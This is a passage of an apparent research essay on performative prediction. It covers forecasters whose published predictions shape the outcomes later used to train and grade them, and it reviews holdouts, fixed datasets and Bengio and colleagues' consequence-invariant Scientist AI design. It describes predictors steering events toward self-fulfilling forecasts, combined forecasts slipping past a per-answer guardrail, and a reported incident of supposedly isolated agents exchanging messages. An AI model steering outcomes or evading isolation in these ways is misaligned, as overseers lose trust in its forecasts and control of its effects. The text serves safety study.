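These results suggest discarding any data that a model has influenced, but Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a use for it other than as training labels. They study a model that is tried on a sample and then released to the population, such as a navigation app tested in San Francisco before its release to the entire Bay Area. Drivers avoid routes where the app predicts congestion, which changes the traffic data used to retrain it.

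They prove upper limits on how much worse the model may do in the population than the best available model. Part of the limit comes from the model's influence on its own training sample. If at most $m$ of the $n$ sampled units change in response to predictions in any round, this part is proportional to

$$\frac{a^{T-1}-1}{a-1}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad a = \varepsilon(1+L).$$

$T$ is the number of rounds of training, $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model and to earlier data, and $L$ measures how strongly the refitted model responds to the data. The constant $p$ comes from how the theory measures the distance between two sets of data. After six rounds, the first factor is about 1.9 if $a$ is 0.5, exactly 5 if $a$ is 1, and about 13 if $a$ is 1.5. These figures only bound the possible damage, so a larger one does not prove that the retrained model is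 worse.

The limits depend on three conditions. The loss must have a single bowl-shaped minimum, which the losses of neural networks generally lack. It must also vary smoothly with the data and the model's settings. And a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. A panic that begins abruptly once a forecast passes some threshold would violate the third condition.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the model from the first round, before its predictions had affected the sample, because it has the tightest guarantee. The later, distorted samples help estimate how many people in the population will react to the predictions, and a better estimate tightens the guarantee for the first model.

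Suppose that 30, 10 and 20 people out of a sample of 1,000 react in three successive rounds. Using only the round with the most reactions, the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 3.9 percent of the population will react. Using all three rounds lowers that figure to about 2.4 percent. Retraining improves the guarantee in this limited sense, but the guarantee for the retrained model itself is weaker.

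Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 percent. The logistic loss of a model refitted to the changed records could be up to 0.30 higher in the population than in the sample, with 0.29 of this due to the changes and 0.01 to the limited size of the sample. This is a loose guarantee, since a model that gives everybody a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69. They present the calculation as an illustration because the agency's past predictions were not available. It treats every recorded change as a response to the model, although some would have happened anyway.

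The method does not transfer directly to forecast holdouts. The navigation company can see which drivers changed route, but nobody can see whether a forecast made a particular retailer's shares fall. The estimate also assumes that the sample reacts at the same rate as the population. A holdout is meant to make withheld questions react less than released ones, so its reaction rate is weak evidence of what happens after release. The advice to keep the first model is easier to apply, but a model of share prices goes out of date even if nobody reads its forecasts.

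### Separate pools for forecasters

A holdout that controls only the release of forecasts can fail if the training pool mixes outcomes from withheld and released questions. Suppose a predictor has published a 95 percent chance of a fall for each of 10,000 retailers like the one in the earlier example, and 9,500 of them fell. Its operators then withhold the forecasts on 500 similar retailers, and 150 of these fall, the clean rate of 30 percent. A model trained on all 10,500 outcomes with equal weight will forecast 92 percent. To bring that forecast down to 35 percent, the operators would need 120,000 clean outcomes.

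Operators therefore need to separate the training data as well as the releases. In a holdout, data diversion means training the forecaster only on withheld questions, which leaves it with 5 percent of the data if operators withhold one forecast in twenty. It would probably score worse than a forecaster trained on everything, partly because it has less data. A fairer comparison would train the second forecaster on an equally small random sample of all outcomes, and score both on withheld questions that neither has trained on.

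Separate pools don't help if the two forecasters influence the same events, so the operators need the shared random draw as well.

### What a successor inherits

New versions of a model usually replace old ones gradually, so the old version still influences events while the new one is being tested. Zheng and Zhao (2025), of the games company Roblox, describe this problem for recommenders in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. Companies evaluate a new model on user data that the current system has shaped, or test it on only a small group of users.

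In the example of the retailer's shares, this can favour the current version. Suppose the current version publishes a forecast of 95 percent and causes the sell-off, while a successor being tested with a few users forecasts 30 percent. The table gives the expected squared error of each forecast.

| | If nobody has read any forecast | While the current version's forecast is public |
|---|---|---|
| Current version (95 percent) | 0.6325 | 0.0475 |
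| Successor (30 percent) | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The successor forecasts the undisturbed market much better than the current version, but it loses the test by a factor of ten. Withholding the successor's forecasts would not change this, because the successor did not cause the sell-off. The operators would have to withhold the current version's forecasts on the same questions. Grading the successor on questions the current version has already answered rewards it for agreeing with that version.

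Retiring the old version does not remove its influence from the records. A successor trained on last year's price falls, bankruptcies and credit ratings learns from events that the old forecasts helped to cause, even if the forecasts are not in its training data. It may repeat those forecasts and cause similar events, which enter the records used to train the next version. A new holdout limits this only to the extent that its clean labels outweigh the older ones in training.

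To prevent this contamination, operators would have to record every forecast that earlier versions released on each outcome or a related one, and keep these records when they change versions. They could then exclude the affected outcomes when they fit and compare successors. They cannot simply delete an affected event, such as a bankruptcy, from a successor's inputs, because the successor would still need that information to forecast the consequences.

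Questions that are still open when the operators switch versions need the same care. If the old version published a forecast in January about whether a lender will fail by June, and the new one takes over in March, the new version's holdout should exclude that question because readers have had two months to act on the forecast.

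## Language models asked the same question by many people

Operators who track every forecast that earlier versions released can still contaminate a holdout with answers the current version gives elsewhere. Suppose the retailer's shares are in the news, and 5,000 people ask a popular chatbot whether they will fall 10 percent by the end of the month. The company behind the chatbot also runs a separate training pipeline that asks the same version of the model this question, records the forecast without showing it to anyone, and later uses the outcome as a label. The pipeline logs the forecast as withheld, but 5,000 people have read the chatbot's answer to the same question. The chatbot doesn't randomize whether to withhold its forecast, and even a separate random draw for each conversation would rarely keep the forecast from everyone.

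A model's forecast can affect a share price through users who receive it, a stored answer, an article that quotes the chatbot, or a software agent that trades on the model's output. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but apparently not all.

### Asking the same weights again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

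A language model can answer the same question differently even with the temperature at zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which one model was asked 1,000 times at that setting to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Fixing the order made all 1,000 texts the same, but increased the server's time in a speed test from 26 to 42 seconds.

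The variation in that test hardly changed the content. Variation can matter more in models that reason at length before answering. In these models, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early on can lead to different chains of thought and different accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. But these are probabilities of tokens, and a model can phrase its reasoning differently and still reach the same forecast.

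In three studies, repeated forecasts of the same outcome were close to one another. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) put each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to the same system five times, with a new web search each time. The standard deviation of the forecasts on a question averaged 4.1 percentage points with the model GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with a smaller version. If runs vary independently, two of them typically differ by about 6 points. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested each of 6,075 forecasts of survey responses three times and found that about 96 percent of the variance was between forecasts of different responses rather than between repeated forecasts of the same one. With the right settings, the forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) stayed within 1 percent from run to run.

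A chatbot user therefore learns the pipeline's forecast to within a few points, provided that both put the question in the same way. Changing the instructions around the question can shift the forecast more than rerunning the model does. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* gives an example in which GPT-5.4, working inside a general research program, gave Apple's shares a 43 percent chance of closing above $300 on 19 May 2026. It gave 19 percent inside the researchers' own program, which makes the model calculate a starting probability and then adjust it for each piece of evidence. The shares closed below $300. The researchers chose this example to show their method at its best, but it suggests that a pipeline with elaborate instructions may record a forecast that few ordinary users see. The chatbot's answers would still contaminate the label, but they would move the outcome towards the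 chatbot's forecast instead of the pipeline's.

### Rival models with similar forecasts

A rival developer's forecast normally counts as part of the world that a predictor should anticipate, but this is less reasonable if the rival's model gives almost the same answers. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win in 104 football matches. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast) by only 0.0047 over the typical single model. Much of this agreement may be shared knowledge, since any informed forecaster would rate strong teams above weak ones, but the reason for the agreement makes no difference to a holdout.

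Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This is weaker evidence that the models forecast alike than it appears, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the result, which is 1 or 0, and the models all face the same result. If two forecasters picked unrelated random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen 40 percent of the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

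Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had guessed at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, which was worse than the best single model. There is less evidence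 on confident mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports some that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, but the sample was small, and one comparison that missed statistical significance was based on 12 shared errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms that each ranked applicants using a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. With 20 unrelated rankings, the share would be 0.3 percent. Good rankings should overlap somewhat, because some applicants are better than others. But investors who consult different chatbots about the retailer could similarly end up selling together.

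Some models' forecasts are less alike than others'. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, but Grok 4 and a model that the team had trained on forecasting questions differed more. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score of the best combination of forecasts by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant answer of 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points. They gave no confidence intervals and regard the exact sizes as only indicative. If training on outcomes does make a model's forecasts differ more from those of other models, the forecasts that its operators withhold will be harder to get from a rival model.

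Developers cannot notice contamination by comparing models whose forecasts are alike. If two developers' models start with similar errors and learn from outcomes that both models influenced, their forecasts will drift together.

### Control groups that use a chatbot anyway

A user who gets no forecast may ask another chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with forecasts, but experiments that compare people with and without AI have the same problem in their control groups.

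*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which some participants had an AI assistant and the rest had none. In the control group, 31 percent left the page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6 percent of the control group and inferred it for another 7 percent from sudden jumps in text length. If 13 percent of withheld forecasts reached readers in this way, the dilution formula from the Dane County trial would put the withheld outcomes 13 percent of the way towards the released ones. The share for a chatbot could easily be higher, because its users have not agreed to go without AI.

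Preventing this takes a lot of control. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers blocked the major AI sites for the group without AI, turned off the AI features of Google search, including the summaries above the results, and told students not to look for other tools. Students in the AI group each used a separate account with the memory feature off, so that one student's conversations could not affect another's. A company can't impose these controls on the general public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that control groups in online studies are likely to be contaminated because AI tools are freely available, and says experimenters should verify that the control group did not use them.

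People may also refuse to take part. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid 57 software developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that the results did not reliably measure how much AI speeds up work. A forecasting service that openly withholds some answers could have the same problem if users took their most urgent questions elsewhere. The holdout would then mostly contain questions that mattered little to them, on which forecasts probably have the least influence.

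### Stored answers, articles and trading agents

To save money, a service can store an answer and give it to the next person who asks the same thing. If the chatbot answers the question about the retailer on Monday and the operators put that question into the holdout on Thursday, users may keep receiving Monday's answer unless the operators delete it. Search engines that show AI summaries can cause the same problem. There appears to be no published count of how often people receive stored answers to withheld questions.

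No one seems to have measured how often articles quote a chatbot's forecast, or how many readers act on one. AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text, could also come across these articles. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests AI models on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, and lets agents search the web for news, expert analysis and other people's forecasts. An agent with this access could read a news report of a forecast made by another copy of the same model, and treat it as independent evidence.

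The same agents can buy contracts on either side of a question, and on Polymarket they can also search the whole site for markets worth trading. An instance that can trade may act on its forecast before the operators record it, even if they never show the forecast to anyone. Operators who want clean outcomes therefore have to block the trades as well as withhold the text. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly separate AI agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages during an incident that July, so operators also need to check that instances are isolated.

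It is unknown how much AI agents move real markets. There seems to be no published figure for their share of trading on Kalshi or Polymarket, and the available tests would not show their effect on those markets. In *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), agents trade against recorded Kalshi data on cryptocurrency, weather and sport, so they cannot influence the recorded trades. Frequent, unsophisticated trading could lose money to fees in these tests. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), language models trade with one another on a private platform. Their trades move the price, and each can calculate by how much before trading, but none of the traders are human.

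A trade on a prediction market also does not usually affect the event itself. Buying a contract on tomorrow's rain raises the contract's price but does not change the weather. The trade affects the event only if somebody acts on the new price, as a lender might after seeing the market's odds on a bankruptcy. By contrast, an agent that sells the retailer's shares directly affects the outcome being forecast.

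### How developers train forecasters on outcomes

Most of these forecasters are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores each forecast against the result and training makes better-scoring answers more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) did this with prediction-market questions and news headlines. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to real-world events in general and gave the model only information from before each event. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model gather its own evidence during training, with filters that removed anything published after a cutoff date. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the model forecast the same event on several dates, so that it could learn from each outcome several times.

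| Project | Model trained | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters | As accurate as larger models such as OpenAI's o1, or more so |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Brier score 27% better than before training |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Error of 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
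| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score down from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another |

The projects used different questions, so scores can't be compared between rows. The trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is also too small to mean much on 265 questions, although the trained model cost only about 5 percent as much.

None of the four abstracts mentions withholding forecasts at random. The test questions developers use to score their models are a different kind of holdout, because developers keep them out of training.

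There is good reason to skip the random draw when the events are already over, because the forecaster in training cannot have influenced them. Afifi and colleagues, for example, used about 2,100 Polymarket questions that had resolved before training began. But other models could have influenced those outcomes. Anyone could have asked a chatbot about the questions while they were open, and any answers it gave are part of the history the new model learns from. A date filter does not help, because an article that quotes a forecast usually appears before the event.

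This protection disappears once developers release the forecaster and retrain it on new events. Kehrenberg and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Developers can test for stability by retraining a released model on fresh outcomes and checking whether it hardly changes. A forecaster that has settled on self-fulfilling forecasts would also pass, so passing doesn't prove that training has finished.

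A shared random draw would also be hard to impose on these models. *Future-as-Label* published its trained weights, so anybody can download the forecaster and run it privately. No company has a log of those conversations or can make those copies withhold an answer.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for too long may drift towards forecasts near 0 or 100 percent, and suggests stopping training early. The paper treats this drift as a sign that a model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. Extreme forecasts also matter for a holdout because a public forecast of 95 percent is more likely to start a sell-off than one of 60 percent.

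### Prices as labels

Because events can take months to resolve, a developer could instead score a forecast against a prediction market's price a few days later. This would introduce interference even into questions whose outcomes forecasts can't affect, such as whether it will rain, because trading can move the market price.

Suppose the price would be $m$ without the model, the model forecasts $p$, and the money that follows the model has weight $w$ in the market. The price is then

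$$(1-w)\,m + w\,p.$$

Suppose $m$ is 30 percent and the model forecasts 50 percent. If $w = 0.8$, the price is 46 percent, so the forecast appears to be 4 points too high when it is actually 20 points too high. Refitting the model to that price lowers the forecast to 46 percent, which moves the next price to 42.8 percent. After five rounds, the forecast is still 36.6 percent. Each round multiplies the error by $w$, so the error almost disappears after one round when few traders follow the model. At $w = 0.05$, for example, the first price is 31 percent. A developer would need to know the share of trading that follows the model to tell these two cases apart.

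Selecting between model versions is a greater risk. If a developer compares two versions by how closely their forecasts match market prices, the version with more money traded on its forecasts has an advantage, whether or not those forecasts are better.

### Questions that a model writes from the news

Prediction markets offer a limited number of questions, so developers also create their own. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues added synthetic questions to the ones from their prediction market. Developers can produce many such questions with little effort by giving a language model news articles and having it write questions about what happens next.

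The news stories used to write forecasting questions may already reflect released forecasts. Suppose each of 100 small retailers has a 30 percent chance of a sharp fall in its share price. A chatbot gives its users forecasts of trouble at 20 of them, which raises the chance for those 20 to 95 percent. Journalists then cover all 20, along with 10 of the other 80, and the question writer turns the 30 stories into 30 questions. On average, 73 percent of these retailers will see their shares fall. If the pipeline withholds a random selection of forecasts on these questions, the average for the withheld questions will still be 73 percent, because the chatbot's forecasts had already raised the chances before the draw. To avoid this, the operators would have to draw from a list of companies fixed before any forecast came out.

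Different sources also word the same question differently. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* takes questions from Polymarket, Kalshi and a third benchmark, and checks the whole set for duplicates. A language model may help find them. The paper uses one to group statements with the same meaning, such as two descriptions of a share price that sticks to a round number when options expire. Operators could match questions the same way before a shared random draw, though any pair the model missed would get separate draws.

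### Outcomes that a model judges

Someone has to decide how each event turned out. Price records show whether a share price fell, but deciding whether peace talks made progress takes judgment. Developers with thousands of such questions may have a language model read the news and decide.

The judge may share the forecaster's mistakes. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and graded other models against them. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It often overrated models from its own company the most. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. The study used multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ for news events.

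In a forecast holdout, a judge like this could let a forecaster influence its own label even if no one reads the forecast. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 30 percent of the time, one question in ten is ambiguous, and the judge always resolves the ambiguous ones as the forecaster expected. Labels will then average 37 percent for a forecaster that always predicts the event and 27 percent for one that never does. The oracle designs in earlier sections required labels free of the oracle's influence, and a judge with the same weights as the oracle does not meet that requirement even if the oracle's output is withheld.

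Results can vary with the choice of judge. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, two models checked forecasts for double-counted evidence. GPT-5.6 found it in 5.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.7 percent. Operators can lower the risk by choosing questions that an official record will settle, hiding the forecast from the judge, and having people check a random sample of its decisions.

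### Why the effect may be small

Most questions in these collections would turn out the same whatever a chatbot told people. One system gave the Seattle Mariners a 56 percent chance of winning their baseball game against the St. Louis Cardinals on 24 April 2026, and that forecast did not affect the result. Forecasts might slightly affect other outcomes, such as whether the messaging company Discord will announce a stock-market listing, because executives pay attention to what investors expect. Short deadlines also limit this effect by leaving little time for a forecast to spread. All the questions in the main tests of *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* resolved within a week.

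Even when forecasts can influence an event, one answer rarely has much effect. If one in 50 of the 5,000 people who asked about the retailer sold $2,000 worth of its shares, they would sell $200,000 in total. That is 1 percent of a day's trading if investors normally exchange $20 million worth. The same sum would be ten times the daily trading in a small prediction market with a volume of $20,000, which is another reason not to use that market's prices as labels.

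Spiro looked for AI influence on human forecasters and found none that was statistically significant. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the human crowd's forecast from before November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards what language models would have predicted, but it also moved towards the truth, as forecasters do when they learn more. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, the crowd had closed about 2.3 percent of the gap between its forecast and the models' (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.3 percent).

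Spiro acknowledges that the test was weak. It had a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. The timing is a more serious limitation, because the second forecast dates from shortly after ChatGPT's release, and Spiro measured the pull of the models with GPT-4o and others that did not exist then. The result is evidence about early 2023 but only weak evidence about 2026, when many more people use chatbots and the models forecast better.

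We also can't infer from the small effect of one answer what happens when thousands of people receive it. If 5,000 people consulted independent forecasters, many of the forecasters' mistakes would cancel out. If they all consult the same model, its answers differ by a few points between runs, so nearly everyone gets the same mistake.

An average over all questions can hide contamination concentrated in a few of them. If one question in 100 responds to forecasts, and the labels on those questions are off by 20 percentage points, the average contamination is 0.2 points, which no realistic holdout could detect. A predictor that improves its score by influencing events would gain on those few questions, so operators should first check questions about small companies, thinly traded markets and decisions by people who read forecasts about themselves.

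## Proposals that do not depend on holdouts: fixed training data and set-valued answers

It is hard to withhold a popular model's forecasts from everyone, so some researchers have looked for designs that don't require it. One proposal is to train a predictor only on records that were complete before it released anything. Another is to let people read the forecast and act on it, but to give a set-valued answer.

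### A dataset that closes before release

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the first proposal as part of a design they call Scientist AI. Their predictor $Q$ gives probabilities for statements, such as a statement that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day. Its training starts from a prior $P_0$, a set of initial probabilities that favours simple explanations, and a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from updating the prior on the data:

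$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question and $x$ is the context that comes with the query. The prior and the data determine this number, so the target doesn't depend on what happens after anyone reads it.

The design allows only causal explanations in which the predictor's released forecasts do not cause, directly or indirectly, any record in $D_n$. If the training data end on 31 March and the operators release the predictor on 1 April, no copy can have moved a share price recorded in March, however many copies are running. In a holdout, by contrast, the labels come from events that happen while copies are answering questions.

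The operators have to make this assumption true. If they kept adding new share prices during training while an early version was answering the public, and its answers caused a sell-off, the predictor would have to attribute the sell-off to something else, because the design rules out those answers as a cause.

The predictor is also stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query, so no copy has a record of the forecasts given to other users. Earlier forecasts can still enter through the query, for example when a user pastes in an article that quotes yesterday's answer.

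### Forecasts as interventions

Hearing that a good forecaster gives a retailer a 95 percent chance of a sharp fall is evidence that the retailer is in trouble. Publishing that number also causes some selling. Bengio and colleagues separate the two by treating a released forecast as an intervention, which they write with the operator $\text{do}$. The query

$$Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do}(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = 0.95)\big)$$

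asks for the chance of a fall if the system were made to release 95 percent, whatever it believed. $\tilde Q$ stands for the released forecast, and one of its possible values is "no prediction". The predictor can therefore estimate what would happen if it kept silent, without anyone withholding a forecast.

The estimate depends on what "silent" covers. If the system makes no prediction on one query but answers all the others, the estimate corresponds to $Y_i(0, \mathbf{Z}_{-i})$, the outcome that an ordinary holdout records. The clean outcome requires silence on every query. Bengio and colleagues use the first version in their guardrail, which blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a designated harm by at least a set amount. (The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$.) They use the second to measure the harm from the whole deployment.

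A guardrail that checks each forecast separately can miss a large combined effect. Suppose a lender has a 30 percent chance of collapse, the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of collapse by 0.1 or more, and the system releases 20 forecasts about related firms that each raise them by 0.09. The guardrail allows every forecast, but if the effects add up, the chance of collapse rises to 72 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. If separate operators release forecasts, they would have to share one budget.

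### Training that ignores consequences

A fixed dataset would not help much if developers then picked whichever version had the best results in use. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its released answers bring about. This rules out choosing between versions by their errors after release, which could favor the version that forecasts 95 percent over the one that forecasts 30. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers.

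The formal definition is a symmetry condition. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and gives every event the same prior probability as before. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

For the training process, let $\Pr(Q \to Q')$ be the probability that one training step turns predictor $Q$ into $Q'$, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each query as $Q$ answers the relabelled one. The condition is then

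$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q').$$

The test requires that if two futures are interchangeable on past evidence, swapping their labels changes nothing in the training process except those labels. Training that favoured one of the two futures would fail. The posterior $P_n$ passes because it depends only on the prior and on past data.

The paper illustrates the condition with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast lies between 25 and 75 percent, so every forecast in this range comes true. A predictor could steer the number toward 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above. The mirror image of this world, with up and down exchanged, is equally likely at the start. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 60 percent at position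 5 must therefore forecast 40 percent at position −5. The steering predictor forecasts 75 percent at both positions, so it violates the condition.

The condition does not rule out steering towards zero, because that behaviour is unchanged when the signs are reversed. Share prices also lack this symmetry, since a retailer's fall and its recovery have different causes and probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that a valid relabelling must preserve the logic of the entire world, and that the training condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour. The simpler ban on rewarding consequences is easier to audit, because auditors can read the training code and the rules for choosing a release.

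### What the next dataset lets in

Within one training run, this design removes contamination by the predictor's own copies. But a predictor whose data end in March goes out of date, and Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to train on a larger dataset that includes everything observed since. That dataset contains the consequences of the first predictor's forecasts as ordinary observations. The rule about causes does not exclude them, because it covers only forecasts by the predictor now in training and treats its predecessor as a different system.

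This separation is weak when the two models are near-copies, because the second is trained on events that the first one's forecasts helped to cause. The series of training runs has then favoured forecasts that made themselves come true, even though no single run rewarded influencing events.

The 26 companies in Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation illustrate how quickly this could happen. As before, a company with a base profit of 10 earns $7 + 0.6p$ after the public reads a forecast of $p$. Suppose the first dataset is clean, each later dataset adds an equally large batch of new outcomes, and all forecasts are public. The predictor does not account for readers' responses, so it publishes the average profit in its data. The table compares training on all the accumulated data with training on the latest batch alone.

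| Training run | Forecast, if every run keeps all earlier data | Forecast, if every run uses only the latest batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 17.4 |

Both columns approach 17.5, the value reached without any holdout. Keeping the clean data slows the drift considerably but does not stop it.

Repeated retraining may not converge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates an earlier result that retraining on the newest data converges when $\rho = L\beta/\alpha$ is below 1 and can fail to converge when it is exactly 1. $L$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ describe the shape of the loss function. The new outcomes can also be a biased selection, as when a lender observes outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera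 and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee of convergence. They propose a different training objective that keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable point.

### Recording who said what

Bengio and colleagues also require the operators to record most sources as communication acts, which state that a named source made a claim at a certain time, whether or not the claim is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. If the first predictor forecasts that a retailer is in trouble, the second run's dataset should record the forecast and its date, but should not list the trouble as a fact.

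These labels prevent one kind of double counting. Suppose a retailer has a 30 percent chance of being in trouble, and an article reporting trouble is twice as likely to appear if the retailer is in trouble as if it isn't. Five independent articles would raise the chance to 93 percent. If all five repeat one chatbot's claim, they count as one article and should raise it only to 46 percent. A predictor can make this correction if the records list the chatbot as the source. If a journalist used the chatbot without mentioning it, the records list the journalist instead, and the predictor misses the repetition.

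The labels do not correct for a forecast's effect on outcomes. A closing share price is a direct measurement, so it enters the training data as a fact even if a forecast caused it. To estimate that effect, the later predictor also needs a record of the forecast and enough variation in which forecasts were published. Suppose the first predictor published a 95 percent chance of a fall in share price for each of 400 retailers and made no forecast for another 600. Share prices fell for 380 of the first group and 180 of the second. Without records of the forecasts, the later predictor can calculate only the overall rate of 56 percent. With them, it can calculate a rate of 95 percent for retailers with a published forecast and 30 percent for the rest. But it cannot tell how much of the difference the forecasts caused, because the first predictor may have chosen the 400 weakest retailers. Choosing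 at random which forecasts to publish would solve this problem, but that is another form of holdout.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a small experiment in which operators deliberately create simple situations where forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the training data. Those results could teach a predictor that forecasts have effects, but probably not how strongly a particular retailer's shareholders respond to them.

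Bengio and colleagues' safety argument also covers only a single predictor. Its central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training does not concentrate on them. They leave to future work whether the safety properties hold when several predictors interact.

### Forecasts for people who will read them

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects to forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them, because that situation never applies to the person asking, who knows when asking that they will read the answer.

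The obvious alternative is a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after publication. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) treats such forecasts as the honest ones and studies how far scoring rules reward them. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, a released number $q$ is a fixed point if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do}(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

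This equation may have several solutions, or none. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 is accurate because it drives the investors away, and a forecast of 0.9 is accurate because it attracts money and effort. A forecast of 0.8 is also accurate but unstable, since a slightly higher forecast moves the chance of success up towards 0.9 and a slightly lower one moves it down towards 0.1.

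When an oracle has to give one number, its choice of number affects whether the founder's start-up succeeds. Bengio and colleagues assign that choice to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One rule they allow is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the designers counted a failed start-up as the harm, the scaffold would announce 0.9, and the start-up would then probably succeed. The scaffold would still be steering the outcome, although people could see the rule it followed.

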